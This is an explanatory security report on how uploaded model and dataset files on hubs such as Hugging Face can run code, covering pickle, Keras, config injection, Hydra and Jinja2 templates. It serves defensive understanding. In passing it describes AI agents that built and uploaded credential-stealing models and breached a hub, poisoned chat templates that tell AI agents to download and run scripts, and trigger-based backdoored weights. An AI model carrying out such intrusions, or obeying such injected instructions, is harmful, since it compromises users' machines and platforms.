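# Securing AI model hubs and dataset-sharing platforms against malicious configuration and serialized files

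## What happens to a file uploaded to a model hub, and who is at risk

A model hub is a platform where people publish trained machine-learning models, and usually datasets, for others to download. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of money and computing, so engineers and companies mostly start from one that someone else has trained. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this reliance to the software supply chain, where a product depends on components written by strangers, and finds similar risks.

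The largest hub is Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024. By 26 November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, by the security researcher Düzgün (2026), had found 3,273,389 public model repositories to scan. Kaggle, known for its data-science competitions, had only 5,932 models in the 2024 count but 355,251 datasets, about twice as many as Hugging Face at the time. ModelScope, a Chinese hub, had 5,749 models. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has an online library of models.

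People publish on a hub by uploading files to a repository, a folder with a version history. Most of a model repository's size comes from its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A configuration file specifies what kind of network to build before the weights are loaded, and tokenizer files define how to split text into the pieces the model processes. Chat models also have a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Düzgün notes that the template is usually in its own file or in the tokenizer's configuration, while GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally, stores it with the weights. Some repositories also include Python code for model designs that the standard libraries don't support. A dataset repository holds tables, images or recordings, along with a configuration file that specifies how to read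 them and sometimes a Python script that loads them.

To someone browsing the site, nearly all of this looks like data.

### The life of an upload

Take a student who has trained a small speech-recognition model and uploads it together with her recordings.

The hub first stores the uploaded file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a storage system called Xet, which splits large files into chunks and stores each unique chunk once. The storage software can access every user's files, but it splits them without interpreting their contents, so an uploaded file contains very little that could influence what the software does.

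The hub then scans the files, inspecting them for signs of malice without loading them. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the antivirus program ClamAV checks every file in a repository, and each new commit (a saved change) triggers a scan. For files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, the hub also lists the outside code that each file calls on so that visitors can judge it for themselves, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. The hub also uses scanners from security companies such as JFrog, partly because pickle is not the only format open to abuse, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed.

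The platform takes on real risk when it converts or previews uploads. To show the first rows of the student's dataset in a browser, make them searchable, or offer them in a more convenient format, the hub has to open and interpret the files. It does this with a loader, the library code that opens a model or dataset and prepares it for use. The loader may well be the same code that a user would run at home, but here it runs inside a processing worker, a server process of the platform's own that opens uploads to scan, convert or preview them.

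A worker tends to hold passwords and access tokens because it has to fetch uploads, save results and connect to other services. How much it can reach depends on how the platform has set it up, which outsiders seldom learn. In one public case, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an intruder took secrets, tokens and the worker's source code from a dataset worker and then moved into the internal network, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

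Converting a pickle file to safetensors can also protect later users. Safetensors is a format for model weights that holds only a header and numbers, so the converted file contains none of the code the pickle may have carried. But the converter must first extract the weights from the pickle, which puts the converter at risk instead. Kellas and colleagues observe that publishers often leave the old pickle file in the repository beside the new one, where people can still load it.

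Downloading a file is harmless in itself, since the client software only copies bytes. But Hugging Face users usually get datasets and models through `load_dataset` and `from_pretrained`, which fetch and load the files in a single call, so there is no natural point at which to inspect them first. The hub also has no control over copies that have been downloaded. Some companies keep a mirror of the whole hub on their own networks, and users copy files from one hub to another. After Hugging Face had disabled a set of malicious repositories, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, found one of the files still available on Ollama on 29 November 2026, with a digital fingerprint that matched exactly.

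The last step is loading the file on the downloader's machine. The loader runs with the permissions of whoever started it. On a laptop, it can typically reach the user's documents, saved browser passwords and cloud credentials. On a company's training server, it may have access to the training data and a fast connection to the company's other systems. The malicious uploads that Zhao and colleagues examined stole browser credentials, collected information about the system, or opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's computer.

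### Attackers, victims and assets

A threat model describes who might attack, whom they could hurt and what they want. For hubs, the attacker who needs the least access is an anonymous uploader. Zhao and colleagues assume that attackers can do only what any member of the public can, such as open an account and upload files. Their other main assumption is that users generally trust a well-known hub and its popular contributors, and put convenience ahead of checking.

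That trust makes other people's accounts worth stealing. Developers sometimes leave access tokens in published code, and anyone who finds one can upload files under the developer's name. An attacker can also register a name that an organization has abandoned on the hub. Old scripts and tutorials that still point to the name will then fetch the attacker's files. Kellas and colleagues add typosquatting, the use of a name one typo away from a popular one.

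AI agents are the newest attackers. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog caught an AI agent publishing credential-stealing models on Hugging Face. The agent's first attempt ran on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and exposed its operator's API key and database password. Five hours later the account returned under a new name with a model that contained no weights, and the hub gave no warning about it. The attack used an old technique, a configuration file that points to Python code, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an agent also carried out the July breach from start to finish.

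A malicious file puts both the platform's processing workers and the people who download it at risk, but an attacker has to reach them differently. Downloaders must first choose the file, so the attacker needs a tempting name or a trusted account, and then has to wait. Workers routinely open whatever is uploaded soon after it arrives, and they may use the same credentials for files from unrelated users. There are a great many downloaders, however. Kellas and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that people were downloading repositories with at least one pickle model more than 2.1 billion times a month.

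Credentials are usually the first thing an intruder looks for, because they open the way to the rest. Source code is worth having for its own sake, and it also shows where the next weakness might be. Then there is other customers' data, such as the private models and datasets that companies keep on a hub. The integrity of published files matters most to the largest number of people. Someone who can alter a popular repository reaches all its future downloaders under a name they already trust, and at that point an attack on the platform has become an attack on its users. (Hugging Face reported no evidence of such tampering in July.)

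### How opening a file can do harm

A serialized file stores a program's objects so that they can be rebuilt later, and it can also contain code. A pickle file, for example, is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call nearly any Python function, so a malicious file runs harmful code while the model is loading.

A configuration file can cause code to run. It may specify Python code in the repository for the loader to run, which is called remote code and normally needs the user's permission. It may also contain an expression that a template engine evaluates as code, which is called template injection.

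Some formats, including HDF5, which scientists use for large numerical datasets, let a file include data by reference to another file. The program reading the first file then opens the second with the program's own permissions.

Two terms from computer security help explain why such simple tricks work. Suppose the caretaker of an apartment building has keys to every flat and takes requests through a letterbox. A tenant in flat 3 leaves a note asking him to bring up the parcel from flat 12. If the caretaker does so without checking whose parcel it is, the tenant has robbed a neighbour without having a key to the flat. The letterbox is a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted party reaches a person or program with more authority. The caretaker is a confused deputy, a trusted party that misuses its authority because of untrusted input from someone who lacks that authority.

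A worker that follows a reference out of an uploaded file acts as a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of an uploader who lacks it. The reading program works as designed and runs none of the attacker's code, so a scanner looking for malicious code in the file would find none. Pickle files and remote code give the attacker more control because the uploaded instructions run as part of the worker and can use its access directly.

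A hub has this kind of trust boundary wherever a program interprets an upload, so there is one at the worker and one on each downloader's machine. The hub scans files between these two points, but a file that passes the scan is still untrusted.

### Harm that comes through the model's answers

Someone can also train a model to behave badly, for instance to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. This is a separate problem, because the weights are ordinary numbers and loading them does nothing unusual. The harm comes later, from the model's output, so neither Safetensors nor a scanner that looks for code protects against it. Kellas and colleagues leave manipulated weights out of their threat model on similar grounds and suggest separate, layered defences.

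Poisoned chat templates fall between the two. The ones that Düzgün found on Hugging Face did not break out of the restricted engine that processes them. They added text to the conversation where the user couldn't see it, and in some of the models that text included instructions for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The harm therefore also comes through the model's behaviour, but its cause is a few lines of readable text in a file that the hub stores. A platform or a careful user can check those lines in a way that nobody can yet check billions of weights, so for practical purposes poisoned templates belong with the other malicious files.

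### Kinds of evidence

Much of what is known comes from researchers who read a format's specification or a loader's source code, work out what a hostile file could make the loader do, and often build a harmless example to prove it. This work can show that an attack is possible, at least until somebody changes the code, but not whether anyone has tried it.

Reports of actual breaches show attacks getting past working defences, and they are almost the only public source on what a platform's workers can reach. But there are few such reports, the breached company usually writes them, and companies can't report intrusions they never noticed.

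Scans of live hubs count only the kinds of attack the scanner can recognize. Zhao and colleagues ran their detector for more than three months on a mirror of Hugging Face with about 705,000 models. The detector checked dataset scripts, pickle-type files and one kind of Keras model, so it would have missed attacks by any other route. Download figures also need caution, because hubs count downloads rather than people, and many downloads may come from automated systems.

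In a controlled test, researchers know in advance which files are malicious, so they can measure how many a defence misses and how many harmless files it blocks. But the malicious files may not be representative. Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 to test their own loader against existing tools, and 82 of these were known because one of two scanners had caught them on Hugging Face. They built the other two themselves to get past scanners. The sample therefore includes few files from attackers who are good at avoiding detection, and a defence that does well on it may do worse against those attackers.

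## Format analysis: how loading a saved model can run code

The official documentation for *pickle*, Python's built-in serialization format, warns against ever loading pickle data from an untrusted source. The danger comes from how the format works, so a bug fix can't remove it.

### Pickle as a small machine

A pickle file lists instructions for building an object, whereas most file formats describe the finished object. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file. In source code comments, Python's developers call a pickle "a program for a virtual pickle machine", meaning a simple interpreter inside Python. The interpreter runs the instructions in order until it reaches one named STOP, and it can't repeat instructions or choose between them.

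The machine works with a stack, a pile of objects that instructions add to and remove from at the top. Most instructions do simple things, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering several items into a list. GLOBAL takes the name of a function or class, imports the module that contains it, and puts that function or class on the stack. (Newer pickles mostly use a variant called STACK_GLOBAL.) REDUCE then takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. The developers' overview lists "no function calls" among the machine's limits, even though REDUCE calls functions.

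The following pickle is complete and harmless. It prints the word "hello".

| Step | Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL `builtins print` | Python looks up its `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | MARK | A marker shows where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| 3 | STRING `'hello'` | The text goes on the stack | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
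| 4 | TUPLE | Everything above the marker becomes one group of arguments, and the marker disappears | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| 5 | REDUCE | Python calls `print` with those arguments, and "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| 6 | STOP | Python removes the top object and returns it as the result | empty |

Python prints the word at step 5, before the machine reads step 6. In a real model file, gigabytes of genuine weights could follow the call, and the user would get a working model with no sign that anything else had happened. If the file broke off after step 5, Python would print the word before reporting an error, so code may have run even if loading fails. Checking whether the result is a model after loading a pickle is too late, because any code in thep‍ickle may already have run.

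The format does not distinguish `print` from a function that runs operating-system commands. The machine looks up both by name and calls them the same way. According to the Python manual, the machine will by default import any class or function that it finds in the data.

### Why pickle needs function calls

The file format includes REDUCE because Python can't rebuild every object by copying values back into place. Kellas and colleagues describe an imaginary machine-learning library whose tensors (grids of numbers) keep their weights in a separate file. To restore such a tensor, Python has to call the library's own function for reading that file.

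A class can define a method named `__reduce__` that returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When someone saves an object of that class, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the arguments into the pickle. When someone loads the pickle, the GLOBAL instruction finds the function and REDUCE calls it. The BUILD instruction can then fill in the rest of the object's contents, and may also call a method the class defines.

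An attacker only has to write a class whose `__reduce__` returns some other function. The victim doesn't need a copy of that class, because the pickle contains only the function's name and arguments. The pickle doesn't include the function's code, so the function must already exist on the victim's machine. This is a weak limit in practice, because every Python installation includes functions that run system commands or execute text as Python code.

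Because pickle stores functions by name, a file's references to outside functions and classes all go through a single lookup method, `find_class`, which defenders can replace with a stricter one. Restricted loaders, including PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, build on this. Defenders can also list a file's instructions without running them. The Python manual recommends `python -m pickletools` for untrusted files, because the similar-looking `python -m pickle` loads the file to display it.

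Older versions of Python would call an ordinary function from a pickle only if someone had marked it as safe. Python 2.3, released in 2003, dropped those checks. In comments preserved by Android, the developers describe the change as "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe. Nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the work, although machine learning had such a use fifteen years later.

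### Pickle inside other files

PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, adopted pickle as its official model format in 2018. This effectively made pickle the industry standard, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025). PyTorch model files usually end in `.pt` or `.bin`, so few people who download one see that it contains a pickle. In current versions, the file is normally a ZIP archive. Inside, a file named `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions for rebuilding the model's structure, and the weights are stored separately as raw numbers. The raw numbers can't run code, but PyTorch has to run the pickle instructions to interpret them.

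Joblib, which people often use to save smaller models such as decision trees, also writes a pickle, with the raw contents of large arrays inserted into it. It can compress the file with gzip or several other methods, so a tool may have to decompress the file before it can read any instructions.

NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, saves an ordinary array as a short header followed by numbers, and loading the file doesn't run any code from it. But NumPy also allows object arrays, whose entries can be any Python objects, and it saves those as a pickle in a file with the same `.npy` extension. Its `load` function now rejects object arrays unless the user passes `allow_pickle=True`.

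To find out how common such arrangements are, Liu and colleagues used a program called CodeQL to trace data from the public loading functions of popular machine-learning libraries to pickle's own loading function. They read the code along each path by hand and built a test file to confirm that it worked. They found 22 such paths in five libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and Nvidia's NeMo. Each path unpacks or decodes the file in its own way before the pickle runs, so a file's name is a poor guide to whether loading it involves pickle.

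Many harmless models use pickle, and the existence of these paths doesn't show how often anyone abuses them. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in about 44.9% of them. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle. All of those files could technically run code on the user's machine, but their publishers included Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, who presumably chose pickle for convenience.

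An unusual function call is not enough to show that a particular file is malicious. A popular flair model for finding names in English text calls functions that Hugging Face's scanner marks as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless only after reviewing its operations by hand and reading flair's source code to check that the library needed them. They also note that two other model formats, ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, permit operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack through either.

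### Pickle over a network connection

A pickle can arrive over a network as well as in a file. In April 2026, security researchers disclosed a flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, that let strangers send it one this way (CVE-2026-25874).

LeRobot can divide control of a robot between two programs. As Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains, a PolicyServer on a powerful computer works out the next movements while a RobotClient carries out the current ones. They communicate through gRPC, which lets one program call functions in another across a network. Both programs unpickled the data they received, and according to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the connection had neither authentication nor encryption, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server or the client. The record rates the flaw's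 severity 9.3 out of 10.

Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the flaw, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that another researcher had already told the LeRobot team about it in December 2025. The team acknowledged the risk in January and said this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a research tool, "which is why deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now".

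That is a fair account of how such code comes about, but Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face had created safetensors because pickle is dangerous for machine-learning data. Lobstein also noted that an automatic checker had flagged the unsafe calls, and that LeRobot's programmers had added comments to the code to silence its warnings.

LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1 are vulnerable. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* lists a fix as planned for 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026, but the release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry last updated on 16 July, still gives 0.5.1 as the last affected version and doesn't name a fixed one. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but neither page confirms it. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency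 CISA in the MITRE record, dated the day after publication, lists a public demonstration and no known exploitation.

The same mistake appeared six months later in LMCache, which speeds up servers for large language models by storing results they would otherwise recompute. When LMCache runs as a separate server, it unpickles one kind of message while still reading the arguments, before checking the message's type. Because pickle can run code as it loads data, the later check offers no protection.

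By default, only programs on the same machine can connect to that server, but the project's own example for computer clusters opens it to connections on every network interface, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The server runs as root, the account with full control of the system, in the official container images. No fix existed when JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists versions before 0.5.6 as affected, which implies that 0.5.6 fixed it.

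Neither flaw involves a malicious upload to a hub, and avoiding pickle models would not have prevented either one. LeRobot saves its trained models as safetensors, but its weakness was in how its programs communicated once the model was running.

### Keras and the safe mode that didn't apply

Keras, another widely used neural network library, has a different way of putting code into a model. A Keras model consists of layers, and the saved model describes each one so that Keras can rebuild the network. Most layers come with the library, so a name and a few settings are enough to describe them. When programmers want a small calculation that no standard layer performs, they can use the Lambda layer, which wraps any Python function they write.

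Saving only the name of such a function wouldn't work, because the person who loads the model won't have the function itself. Keras therefore saves the function's compiled code, using a more primitive Python tool called marshal, and stores it as text in the layer's description. (Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) calls this "pickled code", but pickle would have stored only the name.) When somebody loads the model, Keras turns the text back into a function. It may also run the function immediately, because it passes placeholder data through the layers to work out each layer's output size.

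The developers of Keras knew this was risky. Their newer format, `.keras`, has a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, that prevents Keras from rebuilding Lambda functions. Keras still reads its older HDF5 format, whose files end in `.h5` or `.hdf5`. Users open both formats with `load_model` and can pass `safe_mode=True` for either.

The `safe_mode` setting had no effect on models saved in the older `.h5` format. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reproduces a researcher's report that explains why. `load_model` first checks whether the file is in the new format. If it isn't and the file name ends in `.h5` or `.hdf5`, `load_model` passes the file to an older loader, along with some of the user's other settings but not `safe_mode`. The older loader had no safe-mode check of its own, so the model's hidden function ran during loading, and Keras gave no warning or error.

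It is debatable whether this was a bug. The documentation stated that `safe_mode` applied only to the new format, and the researcher accepted that the behaviour was in some sense intentional, but objected that hardly anyone would expect a security setting to be silently ignored. The researcher asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what would happen if they loaded an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`. None guessed correctly, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small and informal, but security researchers have far more reason than most people to be suspicious. The researcher suggested that Keras should at least stop with a clear error.

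The flaw, CVE-2025-9905, has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. It affects Keras 3.0.0 to 3.11.2, and version 3.11.3 fixes it.

HDF5 has no instruction for calling a Python function. A program that reads scientific measurements from HDF5 files could open a malicious Keras model and read the code in it as a long piece of text. The text runs only when a loader such as Keras treats it as code. Analysis of a format therefore has to cover the loader as well, including any old loaders that a library keeps for compatibility.

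### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header. The header, written in a text format called JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

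Take a file with a single tensor called `w`, which has two rows and two columns and contains the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each is a 32-bit floating-point number and so takes up four bytes. The header is:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This is 57 characters long. The standard software adds spaces at the end to bring the length up to a multiple of eight, in this case 64. The complete file is 88 bytes:

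| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length: 64, with the least significant byte first |
| 8–71 | The JSON text and seven spaces | Header |
| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 |

The offsets in the header count from the end of the header, so `[0,16]` means the 16 bytes from byte 72 through byte 87. The loader can check this length against the shape, since two rows times two columns times four bytes is also 16. If there are several tensors, their data must be stored one after another without gaps or overlaps, with nothing left over at the end. The standard loader also rejects headers larger than 100 megabytes.

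Whoever creates a safetensors file can choose the tensors' names, shapes, positions and numbers, but the number type has to come from a fixed list. The format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL, which makes the loader look up a function, or REDUCE, which makes it call one. The loader would treat a tensor named `os.system` like any other tensor. The header may also include free text about the model, such as the library that produced it, but the loader only returns this as text.

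The safetensors loader could still have bugs. If it failed to check a false length or offset, it might read from the wrong part of memory or crash. Developers can fix such a bug without changing the format, whereas pickle's function calls are part of its design. Safetensors also leaves much less room for error. Kellas and colleagues observe that loading a file takes very few kinds of operation, and that independent auditors have examined the format.

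Safetensors protects only the weights, so the configuration, tokenizer and code files beside them are as risky as before. A rule that allowed only safetensors weights would not have blocked the model that an AI agent published in November 2026, because it contained no weights.

### GGUF

GGUF, which dates from August 2023, keeps the model's settings and tokenizer in the same file as the weights. Its header is a series of binary fields rather than JSON, and a length field precedes each string.

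The same tensor `w`, with one setting that identifies the model's design as "llama", gives the following layout:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The letters `GGUF`, which identify the format |
| 4–7 | Format version: 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors: 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of settings: 1 |
| 24–51 | Length of the setting's name (20), then the name, `general.architecture` |
| 52–55 | Type of the setting's value: 8, meaning text |
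| 56–68 | Length of the value (5), then the value, `llama` |
| 69–77 | Length of the tensor's name (1), then the name, `w` |
| 78–97 | Number of dimensions (2), then the size of each (2 and 2) |
| 98–101 | Number type: 0, meaning 32-bit floating point |
| 102–109 | Where the tensor's data begins, counted from the start of the data section: 0 |
| 110–127 | Padding |
| 128–143 | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

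The data section has to start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the file sets a different value. The header ends after 110 bytes, so the file is padded to 128, the next multiple. Real models have hundreds of tensors, most of them in compressed number types that use only a few bits per weight, but the pattern is the same.

GGUF has no instruction for calling a function either. A setting can be a number, a true-or-false value, a piece of text, or a list of these. The loader has more to check than with safetensors, because almost every item comes with a length or a count, and an attacker can falsify any of these. Many programs that read GGUF are written in C or C++. If one of them has a bug that leaves a length unchecked, a malicious file may be able to overwrite the program's memory and sometimes take control of it.

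The model's chat template is usually in the text setting `tokenizer.chat_template`. The GGUF loader reads it as ordinary text, and a template engine runs it later.

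## Loader analysis: how configuration files can run code

A typical `config.json`, the main configuration file of a model on Hugging Face, has entries such as `"vocab_size": 32000` and `"model_type": "llama"`. The loader uses the number to set the size of a table. It looks up "llama" in the library's list of built-in designs and builds the matching one. Someone who edits these entries can break the model or cause the loader to build a different built-in design, but can't add code.

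A configuration file becomes a program if the loader lets an entry name code that is not on an approved list, or evaluates an entry's text as an expression. The file looks the same as one that contains only data. A field is safe only if the loader treats it as a value and never evaluates it.

### Python code in the repository

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has built-in code for many designs, but researchers keep inventing new ones. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains how they can publish a model together with the Python code it relies on. An entry in `config.json` called `auto_map` connects the two. For example:

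`"auto_map": {"AutoModel": "modeling_tiny.TinyModel"}`

With this entry, a user who loads the model through the general class `AutoModel` gets the class `TinyModel` from the repository's `modeling_tiny.py`. The loader downloads and imports that file. Importing a Python file runs its statements, so the publisher's code can run before the loader has built anything. The AI agent that JFrog caught publishing credential-stealing models used this mechanism.

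Transformers normally won't load a model that needs its own code until the user turns on the option `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Hugging Face advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. But unless the user also specifies a commit, the loader fetches the latest version of the code, which the publisher may have changed since the user read it.

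### Running code without permission

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a configuration file run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Many companies forbid that setting and consider model loading safe without it.

When Transformers read `config.json`, it handled some settings individually and copied all the other entries onto an object in memory without checking their names. A file could therefore change settings meant for internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, determined which software calculated attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others.

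The configuration value was normally the name of a built-in method. But in March 2025 Hugging Face had introduced Hub Kernels, a way to publish faster versions of such methods as Python packages on the hub. If the value looked like a repository name, the loader downloaded the package from that repository and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`. An attacker could put harmful code in a package and name that package in the configuration of an ordinary-looking model, which would still work and give the user no warning.

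The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers removed the internal setting when it wrote a configuration file and overrode the public version, `attn_implementation`, when it read one. But it did not remove or override the internal setting in files it read, and an attacker can supply those files.

Pluto Security found that the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, but the narrower range is probably right because Pluto traced the vulnerable code to a specific change in August 2025.

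The number of people exposed is unclear. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between the release of 4.56.0 and the fix, but most of those installations were probably not exploitable, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Pluto argues that the package's limited use concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because the package is common on GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable credentials. Its limited use may well have done both. Pluto reports no attacks that used the flaw.

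Since the fix, the loader has skipped `_attn_implementation_internal` and one similar name when it copies entries from the file. It also rejects packages from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organization unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The permission check is the stronger protection because it would still work if someone found another way to name a package. The two skipped names form a denylist, which fails if the developers overlook a dangerous setting or add a new one. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist of permitted settings.

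Users had little chance of learning that they needed to upgrade. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a single line among routine kernel fixes, and the CVE came out 81 days after the fix. Vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly installations nearly three months after the fix.

A simpler flaw in the same library became public in June 2026. The configuration for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, can specify another model to load inside it. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers 5.2.0 took this inner model's `trust_remote_code` value from the downloaded `config.json`, even if the user had set it to false. The uploader could therefore grant a permission that was supposed to come from the user. Averlon rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) gives 7.7, so such scores are only a rough guide.

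### Building objects by name

Some models need more than simple settings. A speech recognizer may combine several components, each with its own options, and anyone who loads the model has to rebuild the same combination. Many projects use Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, for this purpose. Its function `instantiate` reads entries like these:

```
_target_: torch.nn.Linear
in_features: 4
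out_features: 2
```

Hydra looks up the name after `_target_`, finds a PyTorch class, and calls it with the other entries as arguments. This creates a network layer with four inputs and two outputs.

Hydra's `instantiate` accepts the name of any function as well as any class. If `_target_` is `builtins.print` and the argument is "hello", Hydra prints "hello". Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions similarly look up a function by name and call it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three model libraries whose developers appeared to have overlooked this. The libraries used `instantiate` to create objects of their own classes but passed it whatever a downloaded file contained.

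Nvidia's NeMo stores a model as a `.nemo` archive, with settings in a file called `model_config.yaml` next to the weights. NeMo passed these settings to `instantiate` without checking them, before it started building the model. The flaw seems to have existed since at least 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format. The weights in a `.nemo` archive use PyTorch's format, which contains a pickle. Unit 42 notes that PyTorch's built-in allowlist should stop that pickle from running arbitrary code, but NeMo had no similar safeguard for the settings.

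Avoiding pickle did not stop configuration files from running code in Uni2TS, Salesforce's library for forecasting values such as sales or temperatures. Uni2TS loads only safetensors weights and reads its settings from `config.json`. Hugging Face's tools let a library register a function to decode a particular setting, and the function Uni2TS registered called `instantiate`.

FlexTok, from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, converts images into a form that models can process. It also uses only safetensors, but it could read its settings from the free text in the safetensors header. Because the settings needed to include lists as well as text, FlexTok's developers wrote them in Python notation and decoded them with `ast.literal_eval`. This standard function reads values without running code, although a hostile value can exhaust memory or crash the program. FlexTok then passed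 the decoded settings to `instantiate`. The danger came from how FlexTok used the header text, since the safetensors loader had only returned it.

Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025. FlexTok's researchers added a list of permitted classes in June, and Salesforce released a fix with an allowlist on 31 July (CVE-2026-22584). Nvidia fixed the flaw in NeMo 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304).

Checking names can miss dangerous functions because Python modules import other modules, so a function can also be available under a name that starts with a trusted library's name. NeMo now searches the whole configuration for `_target_` entries, including nested ones, and compares each name with a list of permitted packages. It then looks up the object and checks its class and the module it comes from. Hydra's developers instead wrote a check that compares names with a list of forbidden functions before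 looking anything up. Unit 42 considers this check trivial to evade, and Hydra's developers warn in the documentation against relying on it alone. As of January 2026, no Hydra release included it.

By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited these flaws. It had counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Some of those may use Hydra only for settings that their own developers write, so the number of vulnerable libraries could be much lower. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a product that detects such models and so has an interest in the problem looking large, but the developers of all three libraries accepted the findings and changed their code.

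### Templates

Jinja2 is a template engine, a program that fills in the blanks in a text. Web developers use it to produce pages. Suppose the template is:

`Dear {{ name }}, your {{ count }} tickets cost {{ count * 12 }} euros.`

If the name is Ana and the count is 3, Jinja2 produces "Dear Ana, your 3 tickets cost 36 euros." It copies the name and count and calculates the total. Templates can also contain loops and conditions.

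Chat models need a template because a language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with marks showing where each message starts and who wrote it. Different model families were trained with different marks and may answer badly if given the wrong ones. Some were also trained with a description of the available tools in a certain place. With a template for each model, one program can serve models from many publishers.

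A Jinja2 expression can look up an object's attributes and call its methods. Because Python objects are connected through their classes and functions, an attacker can start from an ordinary object and follow these connections to functions that run operating-system commands. Jinja2 has a sandbox that blocks the internal attributes needed for this, but programmers have to choose it over the standard `Environment`, which doesn't have these restrictions.

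CVE-2024-34359, a 2024 flaw also known as Llama Drama, let a malicious model run code on the user's machine through llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python. The package rendered the chat template from the model file without a sandbox. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw, since patched, a severity of 9.7. A less severe flaw involving chat templates in vLLM, a program for serving models, was fixed in late 2025 (CVE-2025-61620, rated 6.5).

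SGLang, another serving program, had the same weakness as llama-cpp-python. Its reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, rendered the model's chat template in the standard `Environment`, so a template in a GGUF file could run code on the server. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the details of this flaw, CVE-2026-5760, on 20 April 2026.

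The code ran when a reranking request arrived, after the model had loaded, so a tester who loaded the model in isolation and watched for odd behaviour would have seen none.

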